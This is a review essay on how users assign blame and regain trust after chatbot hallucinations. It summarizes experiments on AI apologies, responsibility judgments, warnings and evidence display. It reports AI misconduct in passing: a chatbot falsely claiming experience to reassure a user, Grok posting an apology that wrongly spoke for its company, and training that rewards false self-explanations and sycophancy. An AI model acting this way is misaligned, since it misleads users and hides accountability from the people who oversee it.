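Blaming the chatbot is an internal attribution, and blaming the developers or the question is an external one. Blaming out-of-date data is harder to classify, because data comes from outside the system but a user can't separate a chatbot from what it learned. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin count an AI that admits to using inaccurate data as blaming itself. Two studies of internal attribution may therefore be testing quite different replies.

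Accepting blame is also different from giving a cause. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) list twelve components of a human apology, with responsibility and explanation as separate items. In their example, a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book accepts the blame by saying "I was being incredibly careless" and explains the accident by saying that he was checking his phone. The sample reply about court records explains the error without accepting blame for it, while "that was my fault" would accept blame without explaining the error. An experiment that changes who is blamed can easily change the explanation too.

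*Strategies for Addressing Hallucinations in Generative AI* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024), a conference paper, addresses this choice specifically for hallucinations. It studies attribution together with politeness and anthropomorphism (seeing human qualities, such as intentions or feelings, in a machine). The paper's public catalogue entries list keywords but no abstract, so they don't show how the study worked or what it found, and no journal version seems to have followed. The best available evidence therefore comes from experiments on other kinds of AI error.

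### An AI doctor's bad advice

Chen and colleagues recruited 512 people through a Chinese survey platform and asked them to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil. All but one had used such services at least five times. Participants rated their trust three times: at the start, after reading advice that the researchers had written to clash with what people already knew, and after reading the whole conversation, which now included the doctor's response to its error.

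In half the conversations, the chatbot said it had retrieved inaccurate information, and in the other half it said the user hadn't provided enough. It also offered either detailed dosage advice with web links or sympathy, such as "Dear friend, I truly understand your concern about your health". It appeared either as a fictional doctor with human features or as an ordinary ChatGPT window.

Trust fell from 5.35 out of 7 to 3.19 after the bad advice and recovered only to 3.88 overall. It reached 3.99 when the chatbot doctor blamed itself and 3.77 when it blamed the user. Self-blame restored about 37% of the lost trust, and blaming the user about 27%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.041) but small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one whose doctor blamed itself would be more trusting about 55% of the time, assuming the ratings follow bell curves.

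In this experiment, the effect of blame depended on the rest of the conversation. Everyone read some kind of response, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one. The table gives the average final trust rating in each of the eight groups of about 64 people.

| The doctor's response | ChatGPT window | Human-like doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed itself and gave information | 4.11 | 3.89 |
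| Blamed itself and gave sympathy | 3.82 | 4.13 |
| Blamed the user and gave information | 3.36 | 3.73 |
| Blamed the user and gave sympathy | 3.61 | 4.38 |

With groups this small, two averages need to differ by roughly 0.4 before we can be fairly confident that the gap isn't due to chance. The clearest failure to restore trust came when the plain chat window blamed the user and then gave more information. Trust was then barely higher than straight after the bad advice.

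Whom the chatbot blamed made a noticeable difference to trust only in the plain chat window, where trust averaged 3.96 when the chatbot blamed itself and 3.49 when it blamed the user. With the human-like doctor, the averages were 4.01 and 4.06, respectively. Chen and colleagues conclude that a human-like doctor does better by blaming an external cause, but a gap of 0.05 is too small to support that conclusion.

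They also conclude that self-blame works better with information, and that blaming the user works better with sympathy. The results support only the second claim. When the chatbot blamed the user, sympathy did much better than information (3.99 and 3.54), but when it blamed itself, the two did about equally well (3.98 and 4.00).

The human-like doctor that blamed the user sympathetically had the highest average trust rating in the table. Its lead over the human-like doctor that blamed itself sympathetically could easily be chance, but there is no sign that blaming the user reduced trust. This is uncomfortable, because a company that cared only about trust ratings would have no reason to stop its sympathetic, human-like doctor from blaming patients.

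However, participants only partly believed the doctor's account. When the doctor had blamed the user, they still rated the idea that the AI had retrieved inaccurate information at an average of 3.54 out of 7, which leans only slightly towards rejecting it. A user who has seen the system give bad advice may accept a sympathetic excuse without fully agreeing with it.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people see a human-like doctor as a social being with intentions and emotions, and a plain chat window as a tool. They suggest that people therefore expect the tool to take responsibility for its faults, but readily understand and forgive the human-like doctor. The experiment did not measure these perceptions. The researchers tested one causal chain, in which sympathy raised trust and trust went with a greater intention to use AI doctors again. That analysis left out the attribution of blame, so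 it can't show why self-blame helped.

### The opposite pattern in a stock-market game

An earlier experiment found nearly the opposite. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, Kim and Song (2021) had 193 people play an investment game with advice from an AI agent. Each participant made 40 choices, in five rounds of eight, so the researchers could track trust as it grew, broke and recovered. A human-like agent restored trust better when it blamed itself, while a machine-like agent did better when it blamed something external.

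| Type of system | Kim and Song: investment advice | Chen and colleagues: health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Self-blame worked better | No clear difference |
| Machine-like | External blame worked better | Self-blame worked better |

The two studies directly conflict over machine-like systems, which is unfortunate because most chatbots have no face and appear in a plain window. The disagreement is easy to miss because one passage in Chen and colleagues' paper states the opposite of what Kim and Song found for human-like agents, which makes the two studies look more alike than they are.

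Both papers draw on the theory that people apply social rules to computers, which is consistent with either result. People might expect a human-like agent to accept blame, as a decent person would, or they might forgive it for blaming circumstances, as they would forgive a friend. Kim and Song combine the theory with automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on machines. Someone who assumes that machines are accurate might find an external cause more believable and keep trusting the machine. But Chen and colleagues' participants could have reasoned the same way about an AI doctor, and they seem not to have.

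A more mundane explanation is that the external causes were not equally believable or equally rude. Share prices move for reasons nobody foresaw, so an investment adviser can often blame the market without insulting anyone. The AI doctor in Chen and colleagues' study blamed the user, which threatens the user's face, in Brown and Levinson's terms. Sympathy might soften that threat, which would explain why blaming the user did so badly when the doctor offered only information. To test this, researchers could have the same AI doctor blame either the patient or an outdated medical guideline, since both are external causes but only blaming the patient criticizes the reader.

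The tasks differed too. Kim and Song's participants made repeated choices with the agent's advice, while Chen and colleagues' participants read one conversation about a supplement. People who have seen an adviser succeed in earlier rounds have some reason to treat a failure as bad luck, unlike people who have read only one piece of advice and know it was bad.

People's beliefs about whether a machine can improve may also matter. *I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* (2023) describes a similar stock-market game with 150 people. The researchers presented AI as either able to improve or fixed in its abilities. After the error, trust fell less when the agent blamed an external cause than when it blamed itself. Trust recovered most among people who saw AI as fixed and whose agent blamed an external cause.

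This fits Weiner's point about lasting causes. If a machine can't improve, "it was my fault" means that the fault is still there, whereas an external cause may not recur. If a machine can learn, the same admission might lead to a correction. Chen and colleagues take this more hopeful view when they suggest that people expect an AI doctor that admits fault to correct itself.

The lawyer would be wrong to expect this from most chatbots, because admitting an error doesn't retrain them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that chatbots often make another error after admitting one.

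### Honest or competent?

Harland and colleagues describe three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy: ability, integrity and benevolence. Admitting "I made that case up" can make the chatbot seem to have more integrity but less ability, and blaming outdated records can do the opposite.

The overall effect then depends on how much weight a user gives each quality. Suppose an admission raises the chatbot's perceived integrity by two points and lowers its perceived ability by one. If the lawyer weights them equally, her trust rises by 0.5 points (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1). If a colleague reads the same admission and forms the same impressions but gives ability 80% of the weight, his trust falls by 0.4 points (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1).

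Chen and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect such a split because their trust score averaged ratings of three statements: that the doctor seemed trustworthy, that it was competent and reliable, and that it was willing to look after patients' health interests. If self-blame made the doctor seem more trustworthy but less competent, the two changes would partly cancel out. This might be one reason the effect of blame was so small, but it is equally possible that people didn't care much what the doctor blamed.

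Research on trust between people suggests that the best response depends on whether the failure cast doubt on someone's competence or their integrity. According to Chen and colleagues, work by Kim and others in 2006 found that after a failure of competence, taking the blame restores trust better than blaming something external. *Repairing trust with individuals* (2013) compared apologies with denials and found that people trusted the offender less after a denial than after an apology if the failure was one of competence, and the reverse if it was one of integrity.

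For example, if an accountant misfiles a tax return because she misread a rule, admitting it does her little harm, since good accountants sometimes misread rules. If her client suspects that she misfiled it on purpose, admitting it confirms the fraud, and even one deliberate fraud is strong evidence that she is dishonest. Denying it at least leaves some doubt.

A hallucination is hard to classify because it is technically a failure of competence, but a made-up case with a court and a page number looks very much like a lie. Two users could agree on every fact about the error and still react differently to an admission. A user who sees *Harlow* as a mistake might respond well, while a user who sees it as a deception might take "I made that case up" as a confession of dishonesty.

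An apology can both gain and lose trust, even after a clear failure of integrity. In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, Brühl, Basel and Kury ran an experiment with 368 people to compare responses from an organization that had behaved unethically. An apology gained trust relative to an excuse or a refusal because people found it more credible, but it also lost trust in another way. The researchers call it a double-edged sword. This is a reason to measure the separate effects of an admission as well as the final level of trust.

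Explaining exactly what went wrong may matter more than assigning blame. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* describes an experiment in which people worked alongside a robot that, by design, picked up some wrong boxes. The robot then apologized, denied the error, promised to do better, or explained the error by saying "I see that was the wrong serial number", which doesn't blame anyone. The explanation helped the robot's perceived integrity more than the other responses did, whether the robot looked human or mechanical.

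A robot's reputation for ability may be harder to restore. Harland and colleagues mention early research in which a robot's apology made it likeable again but did less to restore its perceived intelligence. This reaction seems sensible, since the robot had just made a mistake and had only apologized for it.

### Does seeing a mind in the chatbot raise trust?

If the best choice of whom to blame depends on how human a system seems, it helps to know how seeing a human-like mind in it affects trust. Chen and colleagues' human-like doctor ended with a trust rating of 4.03, compared with 3.72 for the plain chat window. But a doctor's face can make a system seem more intelligent, caring or conscious, and these impressions may not all affect trust in the same way.

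In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness, on a scale from 1 to 100. Participants also separately rated its capacity for ten states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear. Most people rated it much higher on intelligence than on experience, with average ratings of 59 and 12. For consciousness, 43% chose the lowest possible rating.

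The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants. Both the advice and people's own first answers were right about 62% of the time. When the advice disagreed with their first answer, people switched 58% of the time.

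People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow its advice more often. The correlation between consciousness ratings and advice-taking was −0.10, and the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was a positive one. It is still unclear whether there is a small negative relationship.

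People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it had more capacity for feelings took it slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile or biased. A capacity for feelings also doesn't help with factual questions, such as the population of Colombia, so the result might differ for advice about a divorce.

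This shows that people can report more trust in a chatbot without relying on it more, but trust ratings still have some value. People's stated trust in ChatGPT's advice on this task correlated fairly strongly with how often they took it (0.58). The ratings seem to have been misleading only for the part of trust that went with seeing ChatGPT as conscious. A company that made its chatbot seem more conscious might therefore get higher trust scores without users relying on it more. Users might even rely on it less if they mainly noticed its apparent emotions.

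The evidence is correlational because the researchers measured people's beliefs about ChatGPT without changing them. People who already rely on ChatGPT for facts may come to think of it as intelligent. Participants also never learned which advice was wrong. Those who received more accurate advice were no more willing to accept it, and people took advice about as often in the last 20 questions as in the first 20. The study therefore can't show how seeing a mind in a chatbot affects trust after a known error.

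*Anger Against the Algorithm?* (2024) comes closer to that question. In its experiment with 210 people, those who saw a generative AI as more human rated it as more reliable and felt less anger and frustration about its error. The researchers therefore recommend human-like interfaces. This is a little worrying, because a human-like interface doesn't make a system more reliable, and annoyance might prompt a user to check the next answer.

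Human-like design could also backfire. *Who is to blame when AI fails?* (2026), a conference abstract on customer service, argues that human-like design raises expectations of competence and responsibility, which may make customers react more strongly when the chatbot fails. It could have both effects, softening reactions to small errors and making serious ones seem like a betrayal.

### Is the chatbot's explanation true?

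The experiments on blame treat the cause of an error as something a designer can choose. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the doctor gave each of two groups a different cause for the same bad advice. Unless both causes contributed, one group read a false explanation, and the trust ratings can't show which.

The sample replies about *Harlow* vary in the same way. "The court records I learned from were out of date" is false, because no edition of the records contained the case. The reply that blames the lawyer's question may be partly true, since vague questions make hallucinations more likely, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot invented a case instead of asking which country she meant.

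The reply that blames the developers has some support. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that some training datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. This is one reason models guess in general, but it doesn't prove that such training produced *Harlow*. "I made that case up" is the safest of the four replies. It is true, but it describes the error without explaining it.

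The chatbot can't reliably choose between these accounts, because its explanation may itself be a hallucination. *AI chatbots don't know why they did it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that chatbots learn to produce plausible justifications from examples people wrote, and that these justifications have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

The post may be too sweeping for newer models, which often write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI says that this reasoning can show how a model reached an answer. Some causes of errors also leave a record outside the model. For example, the software around a chatbot can log whether it searched a legal database before replying. An explanation such as "I didn't look this case up" could then be checked against the log, but "I confused two similar cases" would usually still be a guess.

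Training could make false explanations more common. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for replies that users rate highly, and users rate replies that blame outdated data highest. The chatbot would learn to blame outdated data whether or not the data was at fault, even if nobody intended this. OpenAI describes a related problem, in which models become overly agreeable when training gives too much weight to what users prefer.

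OpenAI has tested a way to reward honesty separately from the main answer. After a model answers, it gets a hidden instruction to write a "confession", a report on whether the answer followed its instructions and where the model was uncertain. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, it broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases.

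*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives separate figures for five tests of hallucination.

| Share of all answers | Model confessed | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| It had hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| It had not hallucinated | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to about 95%, so some answers are unaccounted for. Still, the model admitted 93% of its hallucinations (39.2 out of 42.1). That is impressive for a system that can't inspect its own reasons, but more than a fifth of its admissions (11.0 out of 50.2) were to hallucinations that hadn't happened.

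False confessions would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where hallucinations are less frequent than in tests meant to provoke them. Suppose only 5 answers in 100 are hallucinations and the model confesses at the same rates as before. It would admit to nearly all 5, but it would also falsely confess to inventing about 20 of the other 95. About four in five of its confessions would be wrong. The rates might well be better on easier questions, but a user who kept finding the "invented" cases were real would soon ignore the confessions.

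OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model failed to detect its own mistake. More honesty training can't easily fix the second problem. If a model treats *Harlow* as a real case and the lawyer asks what went wrong, its most honest answer may be that it made no mistake.

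## Whom do people hold responsible for a false answer?

Suppose the lawyer cites *Harlow v. Coastal Airways* in a court filing without looking it up, and the judge discovers that the case doesn't exist. Whatever explanation the chatbot gives, the judge, the client and the lawyer will each decide who is responsible. The chatbot helped cause the error by producing the citation, and the lawyer had a duty to check it, but neither fact settles who deserves the blame. Some people will blame the company that built the chatbot.

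According to the path model of blame, a psychological theory by Malle and colleagues, blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone helped to cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it, and could have prevented it. The client meets none of these conditions, but the lawyer meets all three because she filed the citation, should have checked it, and had a legal database to check it in.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this model on 199 Americans acting as mock jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. They looked at pairs of parties who had both helped cause the harm. When one had more of an obligation or ability to prevent it, jurors gave that party at least as much blame as the other 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. When both parties met the same conditions, their shares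 were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. The model therefore predicts who gets more blame much better than how much they get. Jurors also answered questions about cause, obligation and ability just before dividing the blame, which may have made their answers more consistent.

People may not separate cause from blame as clearly as the theory does. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the AI nearly equal average ratings for cause and blame: 56 and 57 in one condition, and 27 and 26 in another.

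### Does using a chatbot excuse the person who publishes the error?

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, asked 1,802 people (448 in the UK, 463 in the US, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore) about a fictional blogger called Robin. Robin wrote a post with a standard language model, with a personalized model trained further on Robin's writing, or with no model, using information from the internet. Robin then skimmed the post and published it.

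For some participants, the post was full of useful information, and they rated from 0 to 100 how much credit Robin deserved. For the others, it was full of harmful disinformation, and they rated how much blame Robin deserved. The table shows how the average rating varied by tool.

| Change in Robin's rating | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: standard model instead of none | −18.5* | −24.7* | −11.8* | no data |
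| Credit: personalized model instead of standard | +14.3* | +17.6* | +5.1 | +17.6* |
| Blame: standard model instead of none | +11.4* | +5.5 | −3.1 | no data |
| Blame: personalized model instead of standard | +1.8 | −2.7 | +5.3* | +3.7 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Singapore has no figures for the version without a model because a programming error showed those participants information about language models before they gave their ratings.

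Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit for a helpful post by 12 to 25 points, but it did not significantly reduce the blame for a harmful one in any country, and in the UK it increased the blame. In the UK and the US, a personalized model restored most of the lost credit, apparently because people saw the result as Robin's own work. In China it restored less than half, a gain that was not statistically significant. Personalizing the model made little difference to blame. The one exception, in China, was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology.

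Many participants thought Robin should have checked the post. One wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Robin only skimmed the post in every version, which is probably why the tool had so little effect on how much participants blamed Robin. The experiment shows that people don't accept a chatbot as an excuse for carelessness, but it didn't test how they would judge someone who checked the post properly and was still fooled.

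It also can't show how people divide responsibility, because participants rated only Robin. Someone who gave Robin 90 points of blame might have given the model's developer 90 points too.

### What users say about their own responsibility

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used AI at least weekly for emotional support. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, shared chat transcripts and gave interviews. Twenty-one said they controlled these conversations and judged the answers for themselves. Many concluded that users are mainly responsible for bad outcomes. One said that "none forced them" to use the AI and that nobody had advised them to trust it.

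Most of these people took the question to be about a generic user, so their answers don't necessarily show that they blamed themselves. People may judge an imaginary user more strictly than they would judge themselves after following bad advice. The researchers also recruited people who used AI often and had mostly found it helpful, and someone who had given up on it might answer differently.

The transcripts suggest that users had less control than they thought. The AI's messages averaged 266 words and the users' averaged 38, and the AI often gave advice very confidently. One participant had cut off an abusive relative and feared being found. The AI falsely claimed that it had "seen many other people" in this situation and that none had been found or harassed by their abusers. If the participant had relaxed their precautions because of this answer, it would seem harsh to hold them mainly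 responsible for the result.

### Is a hallucination the user's mistake?

Some heavy users of AI treat hallucinations as a sign that someone has used the tool badly. *Hallucination as a User Error*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, describes the response to a paper on invented citations in economics. One reader objected that the researchers had tested only GPT-4o, which the reader almost never used because it seemed such a poor model. The blogger predicts that people will increasingly blame users for choosing the wrong model, writing a poor prompt or giving the model an unsuitable task, much as they would blame someone for trying to drill a hole with a screwdriver.

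In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judging stories about badly behaved AI often criticized the human for not understanding the AI's limits. One said they would have switched to another model. Others blamed the programmer.

This view is partly right. A lawyer who asks a general chatbot for precedents and files them unread has made a mistake, and better tools exist. But anyone can see from a screwdriver's shape that it can't drill a hole, whereas a chatbot presents *Harlow* just as it presents a real case. The user needs to know in advance which tasks the chatbot does badly, and the company that built and tested it is much more able to know that.

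The view also makes it easy to excuse the company. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that AI companies are morally responsible for harm from chatbot use even though they can't perfectly control what chatbots produce. The companies keep some control after releasing a chatbot and can monitor how people use it.

Blaming the user is especially hard to justify when the false answer harms someone else. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, a post on a legal blog, responds to readers who blamed gullible users rather than OpenAI when users believed fake quotations about real people. The post argues that this view doesn't fit libel law, and compares the chatbot to an unreliable gossip paper that falsely reports that someone was convicted of child molestation. The person named in the story never chose to read or trust the paper.

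When a company's chatbot gives a false answer, people mostly blame the company and rarely the customer. YouGov's *Consumers hold companies responsible for AI chatbot errors* reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 17 markets. When asked who was most to blame for inaccurate information from a company's chatbot, 54% chose the company using it, 26% chose the developer and 3% chose the customer. People held companies responsible for chatbot errors almost as often (71%) as for errors by customer service staff (76%) or on a website (79%). In one real case, Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, and *New sources of inaccuracy?* notes that the error had legal consequences.

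The YouGov survey and the experiment with Robin seem to give conflicting results about users because they covered different situations. Robin chose the model and published its output, whereas an airline's customer just reads what the airline provides. In both cases, people mostly assigned responsibility to whoever had put the chatbot's words in front of others. By that standard, a judge would blame the lawyer for *Harlow*, though the lawyer could still have a complaint against the chatbot's developer.

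### The user, the tool or the two together

Wang, Grange and colleagues (2024) propose in *Should I Delegate?* that people can attribute a hallucination to themselves, to the tool or to the two acting together. The user's attribution may differ from the cause that the chatbot gives.

Responsibility can reasonably be shared between the user and the model because some errors depend on the combination of the two. Suppose a model that often declines to answer gives false answers to 2% of clear questions and 4% of vague ones, while a model that tends to guess gives false answers to 5% of clear questions and 20% of vague ones. Vagueness alone adds two percentage points and guessing alone adds three, so we might expect an error rate of 7% when they occur together. The other 13 points arise only when a model that guesses is given a vague question.

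What the lawyer blames for the false answer could affect what she does next. If she blames her question, she might reword it and keep relying on the chatbot. If she blames the chatbot, she might stop using it for research. If she blames the combination of the two, she might use it to suggest search terms and find the cases herself.

A 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues describes a planned laboratory experiment on how people delegate work after a hallucination, but reports no results. Participants would talk to an AI tour guide that an experimenter secretly controlled. One group would encounter false facts, a second would get answers that were unfaithful to the conversation, and a third would see no hallucinations. The researchers would record whether people avoided delegating tasks to the guide or stayed engaged.

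The three-way split has no separate category for the company. A lawyer who blames "the tool" might mean the software, its developer or the firm that sold it to her. Some participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* blamed the programmer or developer rather than the software, because they saw that person as the cause of anything it did.

### When people blame the machine

People sometimes blame the AI itself. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot designs, participants considered a scenario about a model whose reasoning was hidden. Thirteen held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user.

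In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, 36% of the mock jurors gave the AI some of the blame in at least one case. One juror gave it 65% of the blame for deleting business data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since the company hadn't been directly involved.

A court can't make an AI system pay damages, so the researchers told jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Three jurors had first divided the blame for a leaked manuscript in the same way, with 15% going to the AI, but they dealt with that 15% very differently.

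| Share of the blame | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a |
| Second juror, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a |
| Third juror, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second kept everyone else's shares in the same proportions to one another. The third blamed the company less than before, although there was more blame to assign.

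In 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user. This figure includes people like the second juror, who rescaled the shares without changing their minds about anyone. After allowing for this rescaling, the figure was 27%. Even that may be slightly too high, because people rarely give exactly the same numbers when they divide blame twice, and a shift of one or two points could count. It would help to know how much the shares drifted among jurors who never blamed the AI.

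The victim of a hallucination is often the user herself. By the third juror's answer, she would then bear 70% of the blame.

A first-person apology can also draw attention away from a company. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, describes what happened after people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualized images of women and underage girls. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, the company sent a stock reply, "legacy media lies". But Grok's account on X had posted an apology saying that Grok deeply regretted one such image and that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues".

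Grok generated the post because a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology". xAI had issued no such apology, and Grok had no means of investigating what went wrong. Reuters initially treated the post as a statement from the company, and other major outlets adapted its story. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologized, and CNBC reported that Grok was fixing lapses in its safeguards.

Readers were therefore told that xAI was sorry and was reviewing what had happened, though the company had said neither. The case involved harmful images rather than a false answer, and it doesn't show whether readers blamed xAI any less. But the same thing could easily happen after a hallucination. If the chatbot told the lawyer that "we are looking into how this happened", she might not report *Harlow* to the developer because she would think someone there already knew about it.

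Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, argue that any language that makes AI sound human implies that the system is responsible for what it does and so distracts people from its developers. They work for EPIC, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of chatbots. They would prefer people to say that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" rather than that it changed its mind.

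A humanlike chatbot may also make people less likely to ask who was responsible. *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which minor errors seemed more normal when a chatbot seemed more human. Users were then less likely to look for a cause and stayed more satisfied with the service.

### Does the word "hallucination" mislead people?

If humanlike language hides the real cause of an error, the word "hallucination" probably does too. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that the word misleads people, and that "confabulation" and "bullshit" are no better. They start from the idea that a metaphor helps us understand something unfamiliar by matching its parts to those of something familiar. A metaphor can fail if the two things are too different, if their parts don't match, or if the familiar thing is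 unclear.

They argue that "hallucination" fails in three ways. A person who hallucinates has a conscious experience of perceiving something, and there is no evidence that chatbots have such experiences. Hallucination is a fault in perception, but a chatbot makes its mistake when it produces language, which is closer to an action. Researchers also don't agree on what human hallucinations are or what causes them.

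Pantsar and Fabry object to calling a chatbot's false answers "confabulation" or "bullshit". "Confabulation" usually means filling a gap in memory with a false story that one believes, but they argue that a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. "Bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. They argue that the term still attributes an agenda to the chatbot.

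Pantsar and Fabry argue that a chatbot's mistakes come from the same process as its correct answers, and occur where the facts don't fit the patterns the model has learned. "Hallucination" makes the error sound like a brief lapse in a system that otherwise perceives the world correctly. They suspect that companies like the word partly because it hides a weakness in their product, and they suggest plain words such as "inaccurate" or "wrong" instead. They also think users share responsibility for dealing with mistakes, but can do so only if they understand how the mistakes arise.

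Supporters of the term "bullshit" agree with much of this. The Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* contrasts ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there but whose eyes usually work. The article argues that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, so it is bullshitting even when it is right. The article also warns that treating programs as agents may shift blame away from users and programmers. Pantsar and Fabry would say that calling a program a bullshitter does that.

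These arguments show that the metaphors are inaccurate, but a person can use an inaccurate metaphor without believing it, as programmers do when they call an error a bug. Pantsar and Fabry reply that chatbots are a riskier case, because people already tend to see minds in machines and may take the words literally. Experiments can test whether they do.

The most relevant experiment found that humanlike wording about AI had little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed responses from 815 Americans, most of whom read articles about language models or recommendation systems in either humanlike or plain wording. For example, some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked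 the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gave the wrong opening hours and a customer arrived to find the restaurant closed.

Across both technologies, the evidence favored little or no difference between the two wordings in how people ranked developers, users or the AI. For language models alone, this result held for developers but was inconclusive for users and the AI. The researchers didn't test the word "hallucination" separately, and a single reading session can't show any effect of hearing it for years.

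The experiment also included a group who read alarming articles about the dangers of AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society became much lower, but they ranked the responsibility of users and developers about the same as before. A smaller change, such as replacing "hallucination" with "wrong answer", probably wouldn't affect those rankings much either. The plainer term could still help the lawyer understand why *Harlow* looked so convincing.

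## How should tools that people rely on be designed?

A good design would help the lawyer reject the made-up case *Harlow v. Coastal Airways* without making her reject real cases too. Trust ratings alone can't show whether a design does this. Designers could change the tool's tone, but the evidence for politeness markers comes from a single quiz experiment. They can also warn users, show them evidence, remove doubtful claims or check answers before displaying them.

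### Do warnings help?

Many chatbots always display a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested such a notice on 419 people, using answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each person read six true answers, six with small falsehoods and six with large ones. For example, the true answer about the sun's color seen from space was white, the small falsehood was pale violet, and the large one was neon green. For about half the participants, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information.

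| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers, accuracy rating from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Small falsehoods, accuracy rating | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Large falsehoods, accuracy rating | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Small falsehoods detected | 25% | 32% |
| Large falsehoods detected | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered belief in false answers and didn't change belief in true ones, which is what a warning should do. But people still missed about two-thirds of the small falsehoods, and the warning didn't stop them from liking or sharing false answers. The false answers about the sun also had odd wording. The violet one began with "Surprisingly", and the green one mentioned a closely guarded secret. A warning may prompt people to notice such clues, but *Harlow* doesn't contain any.

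A German experiment with 508 adults, run in October 2023 and published in 2026, found that a disclaimer had no significant effect on trust. Participants read a chat in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. Those who saw the notice found the chatbot about as trustworthy, and its information about as credible, as those who didn't. More than half the participants failed a check on whether they remembered what they had been told about the data sources, but excluding them didn't change the result.

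The two experiments are compatible, because the German chatbot wrote only true statements and the American warning didn't reduce belief in true answers either. The German result is a good reason to doubt that people read disclaimers, but the experiment didn't test whether a disclaimer protects them from a false answer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also reports that disclaimers did little, though its 52 respondents were mostly young and technically skilled, and they only rated their own reactions.

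Other evidence suggests that warnings can make people more cautious without making them better at judging AI advice. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each made people less likely to follow wrong advice in at least some versions, but they generally didn't get better at deciding when to rely on the AI. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) add in *When Should I Trust This?* that highlighting made people reject more correct answers.

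### Showing evidence beside the answer

A warning alone gives the lawyer nothing to check the answer against. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether web search results would help. They showed 560 people nine answers each: three true, three with small falsehoods and three with large ones. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group got a search bar with the question already typed in and had to run the search themselves.

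| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of true answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of small falsehoods | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy of large falsehoods | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
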